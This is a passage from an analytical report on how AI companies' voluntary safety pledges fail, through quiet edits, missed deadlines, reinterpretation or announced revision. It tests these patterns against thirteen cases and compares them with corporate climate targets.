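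4. A prominent pledge with version numbers, a revision clause and close readers tends to fail through announced revision. Readers would probably notice a silent change, and the clause gives the company a legitimate way to make an open one.

### When silence pays

All four hypotheses rest on a comparison between announcing a change and staying silent. Suppose a company has already decided to loosen a pledge. If it announces the change, it is sure to face some backlash, such as critical articles and unhappy employees. If it stays silent, it faces none unless somebody notices, but the backlash is then worse because critics can object to the secrecy as well as the change.

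The expected cost of silence is the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught. Silence is therefore cheaper when

chance of detection < cost of announcing ÷ cost of being caught

Suppose, purely for illustration, that announcing a change to a pledge does a company 10 units of harm, and being caught after staying silent does 25. The expected harm is the same either way when the chance of detection is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4. At a chance of 0.2, silence does 5 units of harm on average, half as much as announcing, and at 0.8 it does 20, twice as much.

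A silent lapse is less likely to be detected if the pledge is on an unversioned web page, and more likely if it is in a prominent policy with close readers. A revision clause reduces the harm to the company from announcing a change, because the company can point out that it followed its own rules. If the clause cuts that harm from 10 to 5, the break-even chance of detection falls to 0.2, and silence is better for the company only when the chance is lower than that.

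Companies often miss deadlines without saying so, even though outsiders can easily detect a missed date. This is probably because being caught does them little harm, since a company can end most complaints about a late model card by publishing the card. If the penalty for being caught is only 8, a company does better by staying silent than by announcing the delay, even when detection is certain.

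When only the company can judge whether a pledge's trigger has been met, critics have to notice what the company did and then show that it broke the pledge. Suppose they have a 90% chance of noticing and, if they notice, a 30% chance of showing a breach. The chance of catching the company is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is below 0.4. A company might therefore reinterpret a term even in a document that many people read closely.

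Nobody knows how much each kind of failure actually hurts a company, and companies may not weigh that harm at all, since some silent lapses may be oversights. Comparing these harms also leaves out what a company gives up by keeping its pledge, so the comparison can't predict whether the company will keep it.

### Thirteen cases

The table below matches each pledge to the hypothesis that fits its most obvious feature. The cases all come from earlier sections.

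| Pledge | Main feature | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ban on military use (2024) | Unversioned web page | Quiet edit | Quiet edit | Yes |
| Anthropic: copy of the White House commitments (2025) | Unversioned web page | Quiet edit | Quiet edit, at least partly reversed | Yes |
| Google: ban on work on weapons (2025) | Unversioned web page | Quiet edit | Partly announced change | **No** |
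| xAI: safety framework by the Paris summit (2025) | Date | Missed deadline | Missed deadline | Yes |
| Google: model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Countable output | Missed deadline | Missed deadline | Yes |
| xAI: limit on dishonesty (2025–26) | Number | Open breach | Reinterpretation, then quiet edit | **No** |
| OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Trigger the company judges | Reinterpretation | Reinterpretation | Yes |
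| Anthropic: threshold for automated research (July 2026) | Trigger the company judges | Reinterpretation | Announced revision | **No** |
| Anthropic: pledge to pause (2024) | Prominent, versioned policy | Announced revision | Quiet edit | **No** |
| Anthropic: pledge to pause (2026) | Prominent, versioned policy | Announced revision | Announced revision | Yes |
| OpenAI: tests of fine-tuned models (2025) | Versioned policy | Announced revision | Quiet edit | **No** |
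| Meta: models its framework covers (2025) | Versioned policy | Announced revision | Quiet edit | **No** |
| Meta: rule against releasing high-risk models (2026) | Versioned policy | Announced revision | Announced revision | Yes |

Seven of the thirteen cases fit the hypotheses. This is a weak result, because anyone who guessed "quiet edit" every time would have got five right. Some of the cases also suggested the hypotheses, so they aren't an independent test.

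The fourth hypothesis fits its cases worst, since three of the five were quiet edits to versioned policies. A new version number shows that a document has changed, but readers still have to find out which commitments changed. OpenAI's changelog left out the footnote on fine-tuned models, and Meta didn't change the version number.

The pause pledge fits the hypothesis worst, since it had every feature in the hypothesis and still failed silently in 2024. One explanation is that Anthropic could quietly weaken the pledge in 2024 while keeping the general principle, but could not hide its outright removal in 2026. Zhu's published counts don't support this as a general rule, since companies failed to fully announce a larger share of removals (74%, 23 of 31) than of weakenings (68%, 101 of 148).

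Google's principles were on an ordinary web page, but they were famous enough that Google could expect reporters to compare the versions. If companies weigh the harm of announcing a change against the harm of being caught making it quietly, Google should have announced this one in full, because detection was almost certain. It announced the change only in part, so the case counts against that explanation as well as the first hypothesis.

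In the xAI case, the score plainly exceeded the limit, but xAI first argued its way around it and later removed it. A checkable number may make a dispute visible without determining how the company avoids keeping its pledge.

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research instead of reading the old wording generously. That wording may have been too precise to reinterpret, since it required a doubling measured by one defined comparison. OpenAI's clause on misalignment safeguards was easier to reinterpret. This fits Mahoney and Thelen's account of institutions, which implies that people replace precise rules and find new uses for loose ones. The third hypothesis might therefore work better if it covered only vague triggers, but that revision is suggested with the outcomes already known.

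### Silence by type of commitment

The commitments in Zhu's data all come from safety frameworks, so the type of document stays roughly constant while the subject varies. Zhu sorted the commitments into nine categories and calculated the silent revision rate for each. As before, the strict rate counts partly announced changes as unannounced, and the lenient rate does not.

| Subject of the commitment | Changes with an account | Strict rate (95% interval) | Lenient rate |
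|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who reviews and decides | 67 | 0.78 (0.66 to 0.86) | 0.36 |
| Method: how the company runs its tests | 58 | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.82) | 0.41 |
| Mitigation: safeguards not tied to a test result | 34 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.83) | 0.29 |
| Disclosure: what the company will publish | 42 | 0.69 (0.54 to 0.81) | 0.29 |
| Triggers and thresholds | 60 | 0.60 (0.47 to 0.71) | 0.18 |
| Involvement of third parties | 17 | 0.59 (0.36 to 0.78) | 0.41 |
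| Security | 29 | 0.55 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.24 |
| Consequences of a test result | 57 | 0.53 (0.40 to 0.65) | 0.28 |
| Scope: which risks the company tests for | 28 | 0.46 (0.30 to 0.64) | 0.25 |

The order makes sense if companies are more careful about the parts that people read. A journalist or official will probably look first for the risks a framework covers and what happens when a model is dangerous. Fewer readers will check which committee approves a test, or how the company monitors a model after release. Google DeepMind once listed the sources its monitoring would draw on, but in version 3.0 of its framework it cut the list to the words "post-market monitoring".

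A less strategic explanation is that the person writing a changelog may not think a change of committee is worth mentioning. Both explanations predict more silence about governance changes than about scope changes, so the rates can't distinguish between them.

Chance could also account for much of the order. Most of the intervals overlap, and Zhu applied no test across categories. The nine categories form 36 pairs, of which governance and scope have the widest gap, and the widest of 36 gaps will often be large by chance. A standard test would put the probability of a gap that size arising by chance below 1%, but only if those two categories had been chosen in advance. The ranking also changes on the lenient reading, where method and third-party involvement have the highest rates and triggers the lowest.

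The low lenient rate for triggers bears on the third hypothesis. Companies left 36 changes to triggers and thresholds unannounced or partly announced, but they mentioned 25 of these at least vaguely, a higher proportion than in any other category. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.0 replaced these triggers with a regular report. Anthropic announced the new schedule, but not that it had removed the compute trigger.

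When companies change a trigger, they seem more likely to describe the change imprecisely than to leave it unmentioned. This resembles reinterpretation, because in both cases readers know which term is in question but not how much its meaning has changed.

Companies that listed more items in their changelogs tended to leave a smaller share of changes unannounced, but the rank correlation of −0.58 could be due to chance. With only eight revisions, it would have to be stronger than about −0.74 to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance.

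The individual revisions are just as mixed. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each listed six items, yet Microsoft had the highest strict rate of the eight revisions (0.86) and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 had the lowest (0.48). OpenAI and Microsoft each published one item for every 3.5 material changes, but OpenAI's strict rate was 0.57. When Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes, the correlation shrank to −0.13.

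The number of items describes how a company reports a change, so it is not strictly a feature of the pledge, but a promise to keep a changelog is. Anthropic's revision clause includes such a promise, and a company could go further by promising in its clause to list every material change.

### Pledges that outsiders cannot check

The four hypotheses depend on somebody eventually seeing the failure. But many pledges concern what a company does internally, and the company can stop keeping one of these without editing a published page, missing a public deadline or arguing about what a word means.

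The best evidence on such pledges comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The study divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on each indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

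The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9% in one passage, but the scores they report for individual companies fit 17%.)

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security could still score zero, and it might have good reason to keep the details private. Companies had promised to protect their weights but, apart from the commitment on public reporting, had not promised to publish proof. The 17% therefore measures how much outsiders can verify and can't show how many companies broke the pledge.

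Companies sometimes did better on pledges that produce something public. All 16 reported on what their models could do, and 15 reported on inappropriate uses. There was public evidence of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, sharing non-public information with the government. But the pattern isn't consistent. The average score for encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities was 34%, and half the companies scored zero, even though a company that wants people to use a reward programme has good reason to advertise it.

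The average score for marking AI-generated content, 92%, is high partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and so had little to do to meet the commitment. The other eight averaged 84%.

The chance that anyone detects a broken private pledge is close to zero, so a company nearly always loses less by staying silent. If such a pledge fails, it will most likely be a silent lapse that nobody records. A deadline doesn't make detection much more likely when the promised act is private, as with Anthropic's late capability tests in 2024.

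OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its 2023 computing power has the same weakness. It has a number and a date, so under the second hypothesis it should fail visibly in July 2027, but only OpenAI can measure how much computing power it has provided.

### Corporate climate targets for 2020

Climate targets allow a larger test of the second hypothesis, because thousands of companies have promised specific emissions cuts by a specific year. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied 1,041 companies with targets ending in 2020, using reports the companies had filed with CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of its emissions from purchased energy.

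| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it without disclosing the outcome | 320 | 30.7% |

A date and a number did not reliably make failure visible. Of the 408 companies without a reported success, 320 (78%) are in the third row, because their targets disappeared, rather than in the second.

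Some disappearances were harmless, since a company may drop a target because it has adopted a more ambitious one. Finnair's 2020 target had vanished from its financial statements by that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had replaced it with plans to halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. But Jiang and colleagues found that 63% of the companies that had promised to cut their total emissions and then stopped reporting on the target would have missed it, based on the companies' own emissions figures. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

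Jiang and colleagues found news coverage of only three of the 88 companies that reported missing their targets, and of none of the targets that disappeared. Of the 78 sustainability reports they found from the 88 companies, only 26 acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in explicit words like "missed". All twelve companies that issued press releases about the outcome of their targets had met them.

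The researchers found that companies that missed their targets faced no significant penalty overall in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Announcing the targets had improved both media sentiment and environmental ratings, so companies could benefit from a promise even if they later broke it.

All three companies that received press coverage (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear) had admitted the failure in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell about 5.8% and FedEx's about 4.2%, after allowing for the wider market. Both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are too few to establish a cause, but Jiang and colleagues worry that candid companies may suffer more than those that hide a failure.

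The illustrative numbers assumed that being caught hurts a company more than announcing a revision. If admissions attract the coverage, and nobody follows up on companies that say nothing, then announcing hurts more, and silence is the better choice for the company at almost any chance of detection.

Regulation and media coverage may affect how a company's pledge fails. Fewer emissions targets disappeared in countries with a freer press and at companies whose emissions got more media coverage. More disappeared in countries that require environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there may face more pressure to succeed, which would make dropping a target less damaging than missing it. They also suggest that companies in less regulated countries may instead be reporting successes less reliably.

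AI companies' deadlines should be easier to watch, because only a few companies are at the frontier and specialist groups such as The Midas Project follow them closely. No comparable group could easily follow a thousand manufacturers and airlines. Still, the study suggests that a deadline makes a failure visible only if somebody checks when it arrives.

More evidence on climate targets will emerge as later deadlines pass. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reported that 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had disclosed a climate target by 2025, and many of those targets were at risk.

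### Missing cases, company habits and overlapping features

The thirteen cases are a poor sample because each had to be noticed to be included. This matters most for the first hypothesis. A quiet edit that nobody noticed would not appear in the table, so the true share of quiet edits is probably higher. Missed deadlines and announced revisions are easier to find and may be overrepresented. The climate study avoids much of this problem because Jiang and colleagues started with every qualifying target and then looked for the outcome, which nobody has done for AI pledges.

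The cases also come from only five companies, and four of the cases are Anthropic's, so a company's habits could easily be mistaken for effects of a pledge's form. xAI has never published an account of a revision to its framework, so none of its changes could have counted as an announced revision, however prominent the pledge. Wang and colleagues found large differences between companies that had signed nearly the same commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. A company's size, resources and culture may matter more than the wording of its pledges.

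Many pledges have several of these features. OpenAI's promise to publish safety findings with each frontier model release has a countable output, which suggests it would fail through a missed deadline. It also depends on the word "frontier", which OpenAI interprets, and it appeared in a blog post without a version number. After GPT-4.1, one could claim that the pledge supports the third hypothesis by treating its dependence on "frontier" as the main feature. The table has the same problem, because the "main feature" of each pledge is a judgement made after its failure was known.

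Companies choose the features of their pledges. A company that doubts it can keep a promise may word it vaguely or leave out the date. If the pledge later fails through reinterpretation, the vagueness may have reflected those doubts rather than independently caused the failure.

A better test would record the features of current pledges before any of them fails, ideally with coders who don't know the hypotheses. Researchers would then have to wait for about eighty failures to distinguish a success rate of seven in thirteen from the five in thirteen achieved by always guessing the same kind of failure.

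### How two current pledges would fail

Two pledges in Anthropic's policy are suitable for a small test of predictions made in advance, because they have different features but come from the same company and document. Version 3.4 of the policy was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. Each prediction is only about how the pledge would fail if it did.

Anthropic has pledged to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It published one in August 2026, so the next is due by the end of February 2027. The reports are public, so anyone can check whether one is late. If this pledge fails, it will probably be through a missed deadline, with no new report by the start of March while the policy still requires one.

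The prediction would still hold if Anthropic acknowledged the delay and later lengthened the interval, as it did after its late tests in 2024, because the first failure would be the missed date. It would be wrong if the first failure took another form, such as announcing a longer interval before the deadline, deleting the requirement without mentioning it, or publishing a much thinner document as a Risk Report. A full report on time would leave the prediction untested.

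Anthropic also sets dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and keeps an archive of those it has completed or substantially changed. There is some reason to expect it to meet these goals on time. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October 2026 it met a goal on finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early.

Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It can end the delay once it no longer believes its lead is significant.

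The first condition may already be close to being met. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that it concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research, and in November it declared that threshold met on the basis of expected future models. The second condition is much looser, because Anthropic sets no measure for "clear", "soon" or "significant" and acknowledges that it will often have to use its best judgement.

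If this pledge fails, it will probably fail through reinterpretation, because its terms are so loose that Anthropic would not need to edit them. Anthropic would continue development when an informed reader of the July 2026 text would have expected a delay, and would say that the evidence about competitors was not clear enough or that its lead was not significant.

The fourth hypothesis counts against this prediction, because the pledge is in a prominent, versioned policy with a revision clause and many close readers. The prediction would be wrong if Anthropic openly removed or loosened the pledge, as it did with the pause pledge in February, or if it quietly edited the text.

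Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the conditions have been met. They would have the best chance if Anthropic justified going ahead by comparing its risks with those of its competitors, because its policy would then require a Risk Report describing what it knows about their models. If Anthropic wrote in that report that it was well ahead and kept training more capable models without a strong safety argument, readers could compare its explanation with the July wording. Eadicicco reported that the pause that began on 30 November covers the general release of new models. The pledge also covers their development, so the pause would not settle whether the conditions have been met.
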